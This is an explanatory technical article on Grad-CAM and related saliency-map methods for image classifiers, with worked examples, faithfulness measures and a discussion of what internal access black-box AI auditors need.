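# Grad-CAM and gradient-based saliency: dependence on architecture and limits in auditing black-box systems

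## What is claimed about saliency maps and black-box audits?

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, is a technique for explaining the output of a neural network that processes images. It produces a saliency map, usually a heat map laid over the original image, that scores each region by how much it mattered to a particular output. Engineers and researchers use these maps to check whether a classifier reached its answer for a sound reason. Grad-CAM computes its scores from values inside the network, so critics argue that it is a poor tool for auditing AI systems whose internals the auditor cannot see.

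Saliency maps can help developers investigate a classifier's errors. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave a photograph of sheep to ResNet50, a popular image classifier, which reported sheep and also a cow. The class probabilities alone don't show why. The heat map for "cow" was hottest on the one black sheep in the group, and the authors suspected that the training data contained few black sheep. A developer could follow this up by adding pictures of black sheep to the training data. In a second photograph, of two birds, the same classifier gave "bird" 100% and "person" 39%, and the map showed that most of the evidence for "person" came from the bird on the left.

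### Logits, gradients and feature maps

An image classifier takes in pixel values and computes one raw score, or logit, for each class on its list. A logit can be any number. Where the classifier has to pick a single class, a function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k), which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. With only two classes, and logits of 2 for "sheep" and 1 for "cow", the probabilities come out at 0.73 and 0.27. Logits of 7 and 6 give the same pair, so a person who receives only the probabilities has lost some information. (A classifier that may report several objects at once, as in the bird photograph, scores each class separately.)

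A gradient is a list of derivatives of one output score. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the "cow" logit by 0.002, the derivative of that logit with respect to that pixel is about 0.2. Software computes all the derivatives in one backward pass through the network, which requires the network's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it produced on the forward pass. The derivatives can be with respect to the pixels, which gives the input gradient, or with respect to the activations of an internal layer.

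A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. Later layers apply more filters to these grids. The grids shrink to 7 × 7 cells by the end of ResNet50, but they keep the layout of the image, so the top-left cell still corresponds to the top left of the image. Grad-CAM relies on this layout because it adds up one layer's feature maps, weighted using the gradient.

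A transformer processes its input as a sequence of units called tokens, and in every layer an operation called attention passes information between them. The vision transformer, the version for images, cuts the picture into patches and makes each patch a token. It has no ready-made convolutional feature maps for Grad-CAM to add up.

### Faithfulness, deletion and insertion

A heat map can look convincing and still misrepresent the model. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on vision models, separates plausibility, which is agreement with what a person would point to, from fidelity, which is agreement with what the model computes. Most of the literature calls fidelity "faithfulness". If a classifier recognises cats by the grass around them, a map that highlights the grass is faithful, but a test that rewards maps for highlighting the cat would give it a low score.

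Petsiuk and colleagues therefore proposed two scores that do not rely on human judgement. For the deletion score, the tester removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks most important, runs the model on each altered image, and plots the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed. If the ranking is good, the probability drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. The insertion score starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area indicates a good ranking. Fel traces similar measures back to work by Samek and colleagues in 2015.

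In a simple example, the sheep photograph is divided into quarters, and the black sheep fills one of them. Map A ranks that quarter first, and Map B ranks the quarters in the opposite order. The table gives invented probabilities of "cow" after each step.

| Fraction removed or inserted | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
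| Deletion, map B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Insertion, map A | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

Each area is a sum of trapezoids. For map A's deletion curve, it is 0.25 × (0.60/2 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.00/2), or about 0.14. Map A does better on both measures. The two scores mirror each other here only because B reverses A's ranking and the same blank filler replaces the missing quarters each time. With real images, the choice of filler matters a good deal. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may report a balloon when it is shown an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas. They chose a constant colour for deletion and a blurred starting image for insertion.

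Computing either score requires only sending images to the model and reading off a probability, even if someone with full access to the model made the map. The scores also carry over to other outputs. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, a 2020 paper on models that locate objects, replaces the class probability with the similarity between the original detection and the model's output on the damaged image.

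### Who audits, and what they can see

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit as a systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria set in advance. It distinguishes auditors by their tie to the organisation under audit. Internal auditors work for the organisation, and external auditors are independent parties that it hires. Third-party auditors have no such contract, and may be regulators, journalists, non-profits or academic researchers who test a product on their own initiative.

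White-box access lets an auditor see a model's weights, activations and gradients, and train it further. Black-box access lets the auditor choose inputs and observe outputs. Cen and Alur compare the black-box auditor to someone who may crash-test a car, and the auditor with the weights to someone who may also inspect every component. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes an intermediate case, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any computation on the model, including Grad-CAM, but cannot copy its weights.

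Black-box interfaces differ in how much they return. *Adapting in the Dark*, a 2026 paper on improving vision models through their interfaces, reports that most commercial services return class probabilities, which customers need to set thresholds, but often withhold logits, which would make the model easier to copy. *UNBOX*, another 2026 paper, uses only the classifier's probabilities to search for verbal descriptions that strongly activate a class. In *Label Forensics* (2025), the investigator gets only a label for each sentence, without a confidence score. With labels alone, the deletion curve in the table would show only when the answer "cow" disappears.

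Chatbots often return only text. Some interfaces also supply log-probabilities, which express the probability the model assigned to each token of its reply, but access to them has become less dependable. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens, GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned them for at most five and only in some configurations. Google stopped offering them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude models have never offered them.

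Researchers disagree about where black-box access ends and grey-box access begins. Casper and colleagues count token probabilities as grey-box information, whereas *Adapting in the Dark* treats probabilities as black-box and logits as grey-box. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, avoid these labels and rank levels of access, starting with the output alone, then logits or log-probabilities, then the hidden layers one at a time from last to first. These differences matter a great deal for query-based methods but not for Grad-CAM, which needs both activations and gradients, and no ordinary commercial interface returns those.

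### The claim and its missing premise

*LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an explainer that works only by querying a multimodal model, meaning one that takes in several kinds of input, such as images, text and tables. In reviewing earlier work, Qin, Sloan and colleagues write that gradient-based methods such as Grad-CAM are "tied to specific architectures". They add that these methods typically give a separate map for each kind of input, and so offer little insight into how an image and a question together produced an answer. Because the methods also need the model's internal representations, they conclude that gradient and attention methods are "not suitable as general-purpose tools for auditing black-box multimodal systems".

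Some of these claims date back to at least 2018, when Petsiuk and colleagues complained that existing methods required access to the model's internals and that many worked only with certain architectures or layer types. Fel likewise writes that Grad-CAM and its close relatives work only on differentiable convolutional models.

The criticisms are independent of one another. An auditor who has the complete weights of a vision transformer faces the architecture problem but not the access problem, while an auditor who can only query an ordinary CNN faces only the access problem. The modality criticism does not apply to a classifier that takes only photographs as input.

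Qin and colleagues argue that auditors cannot use Grad-CAM on black-box systems because it needs access to a model's internals. Read narrowly, this is true by definition, since a "black-box" system is one whose internals auditors cannot access. As advice to auditors in general, it holds only if auditors usually lack that access.

Whether a system is a black box also depends on who is examining it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines access by the material an investigator can obtain, because the same party may have different access in different incidents. In *LEMON*, for example, Qin and colleagues ran their method on CLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image; LXMERT, which answers questions about pictures; and CaMCheX, a chest X-ray model that Sloan and others published in 2025. Qin's team describes these models as standard and pretrained, but chose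 to treat them as black boxes. That is a fair way to test a query-only method, but it doesn't show that auditors encounter black boxes in practice.

The auditing literature offers better evidence, but it is mixed. In January 2024 Casper and colleagues wrote that, to public knowledge, voluntary external audits of leading proprietary systems had mainly analysed inputs and outputs. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and publicly accessible products. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) write that a company's own teams typically have white-box access, trusted third parties grey-box, regulators grey- or white-box, and outside researchers and users black-box. By contrast, the standard example of a black-box investigator in *AI Forensics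 Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* is an external regulator who arrives after an incident.

None of these authors counted audits, so the proportions are unknown. The premise fails for a developer's own team, which can read every activation, and for anyone with the hardware to run a model whose weights are public. Vadlamani and colleagues name Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as models whose makers have released at least some such details. The premise usually holds for an academic who tests a closed commercial product from outside.

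### Two senses of "model-agnostic"

The comparison table in *LEMON* marks Grad-CAM as not model-agnostic. The term can mean that a method applies to any architecture or that it needs no access to the model's internals. Qin and colleagues use the second meaning when they describe their own method, which interacts with the model only through queries and needs no gradients or attention weights. Cen and Alur also call black-box audits model-agnostic, but the benefit they cite relates to the first meaning, because an auditor can repeat the same test after a developer redesigns the model, provided that the types of input and output stay the same.

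An explanation method that needs no access to a network's internals does not depend on the network's architecture. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, a 2026 paper on detecting manufacturing defects, therefore uses RISE as a control beside Grad-CAM and other methods that read the internals. RISE, developed by Petsiuk and colleagues, hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. If a method with internal access beats RISE on faithfulness, the paper attributes the advantage to the fit between that method and the network's structure. If RISE does as well, internal access has not improved faithfulness.

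A method can require access to a model's weights without requiring a particular architecture. The input gradient, for example, needs no convolutional layer or feature maps. It works on any network that software can differentiate from output back to input, including CNNs and transformers, but not on models such as decision trees, which have no useful gradient. Computing it exactly requires the weights, which an ordinary commercial interface does not provide. Switching from Grad-CAM to the input gradient therefore avoids the architecture objection for an auditor who has a transformer's weights, but does not help one who has only an interface.

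## How does Grad-CAM turn gradients into a heat map?

Grad-CAM combines two older techniques. The input gradient works on any differentiable network but gives noisy maps. Class activation mapping (CAM) gives smoother maps with a clear meaning, but works only on networks with a particular arrangement of final layers.

### The input gradient

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a classifier whose logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, z_c = w · x + b. The size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network's logit is not a weighted sum of pixels, but a weighted sum plus a constant approximates it close to any particular image, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives ∂z_c/∂x. The paper therefore uses these derivatives, called the input gradient, in place of w. For a colour image, each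 pixel's score is the largest absolute derivative across its red, green and blue channels. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass.

This score measures sensitivity, or how far the logit would move if the pixel changed slightly. A pixel's contribution to the logit can be quite different. Suppose a "cow" logit stops rising once half of the cow is visible. In a photograph of a whole cow, no small change to a single pixel moves the logit, so the gradient is zero all over the cow, even though the cow produced the logit. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem as saturation.

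The maps also tend to have bright pixels scattered across the image. Smilkov's team tracked the derivatives for one pixel while shifting the whole image a tiny distance in a random direction. A person could not tell the first image from the last, and the network classified every image correctly, but the derivatives changed sharply. Networks of this kind use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting logit has kinks where its slope can jump.

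SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to several copies of the image, computing a map for each copy, and averaging the maps. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the image's range of values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye because they had no correct map to compare them with.

Some of the noise comes from the network's design. Many CNNs shrink their feature maps by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, so only that position receives a gradient on the backward pass. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that this leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradients of ResNet50. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar build-up of noise, so training cannot be the cause. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced the noise. According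 to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), it is still unsettled whether the remaining noise reflects something the model learned.

### Why maps for different classes look alike

A map for "cat" should differ from a map for "dog", but often it doesn't. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a photograph containing both animals. Guided backpropagation, a version of the input gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map for both classes.

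Discarding the signs of the gradients can make the maps for different classes look alike. If brightening a pixel raises the "cat" logit by 0.2 and lowers the "dog" logit by 0.2, the two derivatives have the same absolute value, so the pixel gets the same score in both maps. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, measured this effect on 1,000 images. For each image, they compared the maps for the classes that the CNN VGG16 ranked highest and lowest; the lowest-ranked class was normally absent from the picture. With guided backpropagation, the correlation between the two maps was close to 1. Methods that keep the signs and add up the channels, including Grad-CAM and a signed version of the input gradient, gave negative correlations.

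Adding the same function g(x) to every logit of a classifier leaves its softmax probabilities unchanged but changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes that we may learn little from the gradient of one logit about how the model separates classes, and lists Grad-CAM among the methods that rely on it. But a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, so Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits when they generated images to illustrate a class.

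### Class activation mapping

CNNs such as VGG16 end in fully connected layers, which mix values from every position in the grid, so the layout of the image is lost before the logits appear. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, replaced these layers with a simpler ending. Global average pooling reduces each feature map to its average, and one linear layer turns the averages into logits. Write A_k(i,j) for the activation in row i and column j of feature map k, N for the number of cells in the grid, and w_k,c for the weight that connects map k to class c. Then:

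z_c = Σ_k w_k,c × (1/N) Σ_ij A_k(i,j)

The order of the two sums makes no difference to the total, so they can swap places:

z_c = (1/N) Σ_ij [ Σ_k w_k,c A_k(i,j) ]

The bracket holds one number for each cell, and this grid is the class activation map. Its average is the logit, apart from any constant bias term, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero. Each cell's value is therefore its exact share of the score, and computing it requires no gradient. Each class has its own weights, so each has its own map. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

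Most networks don't end this way, so Zhou's team had to remove layers from existing networks, add new ones, and continue training on 1.3 million images. The share of images whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet. For AlexNet it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%. An auditor also has reason to avoid this procedure because the map explains the retrained network, not the one under audit.

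### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues kept CAM's weighted sum but found the weights in another way. When several layers lie between the feature maps and the logits, no single weight connects map k to class c. The gradient provides a substitute. The derivative ∂z_c/∂A_k(i,j) is the rate at which the logit rises as the activation in one cell increases. Grad-CAM averages these derivatives over the grid to get one weight for each feature map:

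α_k,c = (1/N) Σ_ij ∂z_c/∂A_k(i,j)

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

L_c(i,j) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k,c A_k(i,j) )

On a network built for CAM, Grad-CAM weights the feature maps in the same proportions as CAM. If each map has N cells, raising one cell of map k by one unit raises that map's average by 1/N and the logit by w_k,c/N. The derivative is therefore w_k,c/N in every cell, and so is its average, α_k,c. The weighted sum is CAM's map divided by N. Rescaling the map for display removes this constant factor, so the only visible difference is that Grad-CAM sets negative cells to zero.

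On this architecture, averaging loses no information because the gradient is the same in every cell. In other networks, the gradient can vary across the grid and averaging removes that variation, so a later variant called HiResCAM omits this step.

Selvaraju's team claimed that Grad-CAM could explain "any CNN-based network without requiring architectural changes or re-training". This claim covers only networks that contain a CNN. The score can be a class logit or any other differentiable output, such as the log-probability of a caption or the score of an answer to a question about a picture. The method has changed little since, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the same steps of computing gradients, averaging them and taking a weighted sum.

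### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two feature maps, each a 2 × 2 grid. Map 1 has an activation of 4 at top left and zeros elsewhere, and the gradient of the "cat" logit is 1 in every cell. Map 2 has an activation of 2 at bottom right and zeros elsewhere, and the gradient is −1 in every cell. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each map, which gives a weight of 1 for map 1 and −1 for map 2.

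| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The finished heat map has a single hot cell, at top left. The bottom-right cell contained evidence against "cat", perhaps a dog, but ReLU set its negative value to zero, so a reader of the map cannot distinguish it from the two empty cells.

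If this network has CAM's architecture, the gradients imply classifier weights of 4 and −4. The averages of the two maps are 1 and 0.5, so the logit is 4 × 1 − 4 × 0.5 = 2. The weighted sums in the table also add up to 2, but the values after ReLU add up to 4 because ReLU removes the evidence against "cat" by setting negative values to zero.

Selvaraju and colleagues also proposed a way to show the evidence against "cat" that is missing from the ordinary heat map. Reversing the sign of every gradient changes the weights to −1 and 1. The weighted sum is then −4 at top left and 2 at bottom right, so after ReLU only the bottom right cell is highlighted. They called the result a counterfactual explanation, because removing the contents of that region should make the network more confident in "cat".

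"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" keeps ReLU in the standard version for a practical reason. When the maps were used to draw boxes around objects, removing ReLU raised the error from 59.65% to 74.98%, because the boxes took in regions that belonged to other classes. Taking the absolute value of each gradient lowered the error slightly, to 58.19%, but made the maps look somewhat worse. The paper notes that most images in that test contain only one class, so the test reveals little about how well the maps distinguish between classes.

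### What each step needs from the model

| Step | What it reads | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Run the image through the network | Activations of one layer | Someone must choose the layer |
| Run backward from one score | Gradient of that score at the chosen layer | Every later operation must be differentiable, and its weights available |
| Average the gradient for each feature map | Nothing new | The layer must consist of channels, each with its own grid |
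| Add up the weighted maps and apply ReLU | The same activations | All the grids must line up with one another |
| Enlarge the result and lay it over the image | Nothing new | Positions in the grid must match positions in the image |

An auditor who has the weights of a vision transformer can complete the first two steps, but must then choose what to treat as the channels and the grid.

The backward pass stops at the chosen layer, so Grad-CAM does not need gradients for the earlier part of the network. Muzellec and colleagues therefore call it a "gray-box" method. Their label describes how much of the network the calculation uses and has a different meaning from "grey-box access" in auditing.

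### Grid size and the choice of layer

For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 produces a 14 × 14 grid, so each cell corresponds to a square of 16 × 16 pixels. ResNet50 produces a 7 × 7 grid, and each cell corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels. Software enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centres with weighted averages of the nearest cells. The smooth contours of a published heat map come from this interpolation, and the layer's output contains no detail finer than the grid.

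Selvaraju and colleagues ran into this limit when they used Grad-CAM maps to help train a model that outlines objects. The model failed to mark bicycles, and they suggested that a 14 × 14 grid was too coarse for such thin shapes. To recover detail, they multiplied the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation, a method they called Guided Grad-CAM. For a picture of a tiger cat, Guided Grad-CAM showed the stripes and pointed ears inside the region the coarse map had marked.

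A finer grid also helped CAM. Zhou and colleagues removed the last few convolutional layers from GoogLeNet, which enlarged its grid from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14. The modified network classified images less accurately than the original but located objects better, with a localization error of 56.40% compared with 60.09%.

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its features are the most abstract ones that still have a spatial layout. Earlier layers have larger grids, but they found that the maps got steadily worse as they moved to earlier layers.

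Rebuffi and colleagues traced the failure to the averaging step. At an early layer, a feature map may respond to fur or edges on both a cat and a dog. Grad-CAM averages that map's gradients over the whole image to get a single weight, so it cannot favour the cat's fur over the dog's, even if the gradients differ between the two animals.

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit when its hottest point falls on the named object or within 15 pixels of it. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM scored 90.3% at its best layer, but at most other layers it scored below the 69.6% achieved by always pointing at the centre of the picture. A developer who picks the wrong layer can therefore get a poor map from a network that classifies well.

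### Variants of the method

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 methods in the CAM family. Most start from a weighted sum of feature maps and differ in how they calculate the weights, which layer they use, or how they test the result.

Grad-CAM++ changes how the gradients become weights. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, observed that Grad-CAM often misses some objects when an image contains several of the same class, and may cover only part of a single object. They illustrated the cause with three feature maps of 80 cells each, in which 15, 4 and 2 cells respond to parts of the object. If the gradient is 1 in the responding cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The maps with few active cells contribute very little to the sum, even though the network relies just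 as heavily on each of their cells.

Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients and gives each cell its own coefficient before adding them up:

weight of map k = Σ_ij a_k(i,j) × ReLU( ∂Y_c/∂A_k(i,j) ), where Y_c = exp(z_c)

In the example, all three maps get a weight of 1 if each active cell's coefficient is one divided by the number of active cells. The general formula for the coefficients uses second and third derivatives. When the layers after the feature maps use only linear operations and ReLU, it simplifies to a_k(i,j) = 1/(2 + g × S_k), where g is the derivative of the logit at that cell and S_k is the sum of the activations in map k. The calculation therefore still takes only one backward pass.

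*Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) found that Grad-CAM++ behaves almost exactly like Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero, and it criticises the formula for the Grad-CAM++ coefficients as numerically unstable and poorly justified. Dropping negative gradients can change the heat map. In the worked example above, map 2 would get a weight of 0 instead of −1, and the picture would stay the same. But if map 2's activation were also at top left, standard Grad-CAM would give that cell 4 − 2 = 2, while the positive-only version would give it 4.

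*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) weights each feature map without gradients, by running the network forward again. It enlarges the feature map to the size of the image and uses it as a mask that leaves visible only the regions where the map is active. The network's score for the class on the masked image becomes the weight. This avoids saturated and noisy gradients but can require one extra run for every feature map, and the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 of them. According to Eshghi and colleagues, a version called gScoreCAM made the method about eight times faster on CLIP by using gradients to select the most promising feature maps first.

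Ablation-CAM (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) also works without gradients. It switches off one feature map at a time and records how much the class score changes. In the worked example, with CAM's architecture, switching off map 1 lowers the "cat" logit from 2 to −2, and switching off map 2 raises it from 2 to 4. The two maps therefore get weights with opposite signs, as they do in Grad-CAM, and the top left cell is again the only hot one.

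Neither Score-CAM nor Ablation-CAM helps an auditor who can only send queries. Score-CAM needs the model's internal feature maps to make its masks, although the scoring afterwards uses only ordinary inputs and outputs. Ablation-CAM needs more access, because someone must change the activations in the middle of a run. Both methods also assume that the feature maps are laid out like the image, so they still depend on the architecture even though they do not use gradients.

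Finer-CAM replaces the single logit being explained with the difference between the logits of the target class and a similar class, such as two species of bird. Eshghi and colleagues report that this improved localisation on photographs of birds and cars. Taking the difference also solves the problem of functions added to every logit, because any such function cancels.

### The original results

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested whether Grad-CAM could locate objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used a standard VGG-16 trained only on class labels. For each image, they kept the cells above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. An answer counted as correct only if both the class and the box were right.

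| Method | Wrong class (top prediction) | Wrong class or box (top prediction) | Wrong class or box (five predictions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 30.38% | 61.12% | 51.46% |
| CAM, on a retrained VGG-16 | 33.40% | 57.20% | 45.14% |
| Grad-CAM | 30.38% | 56.51% | 46.41% |

Grad-CAM narrowly beat CAM on the top prediction but lost to it when each method had five guesses. The narrow win came from Grad-CAM's more accurate classifier. Grad-CAM got both class and box right for 43.49% of images, which is about 62% of the 69.62% that its network classified correctly. The same calculation gives about 64% for CAM. Grad-CAM's advantage was drawing boxes of similar quality without making the classifier worse. The test compares the maps with boxes that people drew, so it measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

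To test faithfulness, Selvaraju's team compared the maps with occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the class score falls. Across 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. A correlation of 1 would mean the same ordering of regions, and 0 would mean no relationship. The team concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the existing methods. The figures support that ranking, but Grad-CAM's correlation is still weak, and someone relying on the heat map would often misjudge which patches affected the score most.

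The human studies tested Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the heat map with guided backpropagation to show finer detail, rather than the heat map alone. In one study, 43 online workers saw visualisations made from images containing two kinds of object and had to name the kind that each visualisation depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone.

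In the other study, 54 workers compared AlexNet with the more accurate VGG-16. They saw only images that both networks had classified correctly, so they had to judge reliability from the visualisations. On a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable, the average score was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. The workers could therefore identify the better network with either method, and they were somewhat more confident when Grad-CAM was added. The paper also described a classifier that confused doctors with nurses, and whose maps pointed to a fault in the training data.

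## When does the map mark regions the model did not use?

Before ReLU, the cells of a Grad-CAM map add up exactly to the logit, apart from any bias term, only when the network ends, as CAM requires, in global average pooling and one linear layer. Averaging the gradient loses no information in such a network. VGG-16 instead passes its feature maps to fully connected layers, which can weight each cell differently, so the averaged gradient can make the map highlight a cell that had no effect on the logit.

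### A two-cell example

Suppose a layer has one feature map, a 2 × 2 grid with activations of 3 at top left and bottom right. A linear layer computes the "cat" logit by multiplying the top-left activation by 1 and the others by 0, so the logit is 3. The gradient is 1 at top left and 0 elsewhere, which averages to 0.25. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by this average, while HiResCAM, an alternative explained below, multiplies each activation by the gradient in its own cell.

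| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Grad-CAM marks both cells equally, although the network used only one of them. If the bottom-right activation rose to 30, the logit would still be 3, but Grad-CAM would assign 7.5 to that unused cell and 0.75 to the top-left cell, which produced the whole score.

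Averaging can also hide a negative weight. If the linear layer's weights are 2 at top left and −1 at bottom right, the logit is 6 − 3 = 3 and the average gradient is again 0.25. Grad-CAM gives the same map as before, so the bottom-right cell appears as evidence for "cat" even though it is evidence against it. ReLU cannot remove this cell because averaging has already made its value positive.

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) treat the general case in *SVD-Fusion CAM*. They arrange the gradient as a matrix with one row for each cell and one column for each feature map. Grad-CAM in effect replaces every row with the average row. The further the real rows are from that average, the less accurately the weights can predict how the score responds to a small change in the activations. In the first example, raising the top-left activation by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.1, and raising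 the bottom-right activation does nothing. Grad-CAM's weights imply a rise of 0.025 in both cases.

*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar result from the theory of fair credit assignment, which requires a method to give no credit to a feature the model does not use. The paper proves that Grad-CAM typically breaks this rule when the derivatives differ across the grid.

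The exact layer matters even in a network that pools at the end. A user can take the last feature maps before or after the activation function (often ReLU) that follows each convolution. The slope of that function can differ from cell to cell, so the gradient before it can vary even when the gradient after it is uniform. Shahbodaghkhan's team used the values before the activation function, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM gave different maps.

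### HiResCAM and its proof

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, drop the averaging step. With the same symbols as before, their map for class c is:

H_c(i,j) = Σ_k ∂z_c/∂A_k(i,j) × A_k(i,j)

For a CNN that ends in one fully connected layer, they prove that this map shows each cell's exact contribution to the logit. Such a layer has a separate weight w_k,c(i,j) for every cell of every feature map:

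z_c = Σ_ij Σ_k w_k,c(i,j) A_k(i,j) + b_c

The derivative of the logit with respect to A_k(i,j) is therefore w_k,c(i,j). Substituting it into the formula for the map gives:

H_c(i,j) = Σ_k w_k,c(i,j) A_k(i,j)

This is exactly the inner sum in the logit. The cells of the map add up to z_c − b_c. A positive cell raised the logit by the amount shown, and a cell that the layer ignores gets zero. Grad-CAM replaces the separate weights for each feature map with their average, which is not used to calculate the logit.

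When a network ends as CAM requires, with global average pooling followed by one fully connected layer, HiResCAM gives the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as networks of this kind. An auditor who applies Grad-CAM to the last feature maps of an ordinary ResNet therefore avoids the averaging problem there but can face it at an earlier layer.

The proof doesn't cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, or earlier layers of any network. In those cases HiResCAM multiplies each activation by a local slope, and the product need not equal the activation's contribution to the score. Draelos and Carin say they know of no gradient-based method that gives class-specific maps with such a guarantee for every CNN. For sensitive uses, they recommend choosing a network the proof covers.

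The HiResCAM paper compared HiResCAM with Grad-CAM on 1,449 photographs, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 rebuilt without global average pooling. It measured the distance between each map and the locations that the network used. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, as the proof guarantees, because its map is the reference. Grad-CAM's average distance on ResNet-34 ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. The maps therefore differ, but it is hard to tell from these distances how badly Grad-CAM would mislead a reader.

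Draelos and Carin also asked online workers to compare 250 pairs of maps. For most classes, the workers more often called the Grad-CAM map bigger, smoother and more focused on the named object. For dogs, they called the Grad-CAM map bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM map bigger in 14%. People who choose a method by eye may therefore prefer the less faithful one. The difference could matter a great deal in chest scans, where, for two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall.

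### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the CAM family on networks that cannot use part of the image. They began with a small untrained CNN that has one convolutional layer with V filters, followed by ReLU, max-pooling and one linear layer. They set to zero every weight that connects the linear layer to the lower half of the grid, and drew the filters and the remaining weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value in any cell satisfies:

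E[L(i,j)] ≥ (V − 20)/√V × √(h′w′/(16π)) × τ²/(hw) × ‖m‖

Here h and w are the height and width of the feature maps, h′ and w′ are the same after pooling, and ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values in the patch of the image that the cell covers. The right-hand side is positive unless the patch is completely black. It does not depend on whether the linear layer can read the cell, so the bound is the same for seen and unseen cells with the same ‖m‖.

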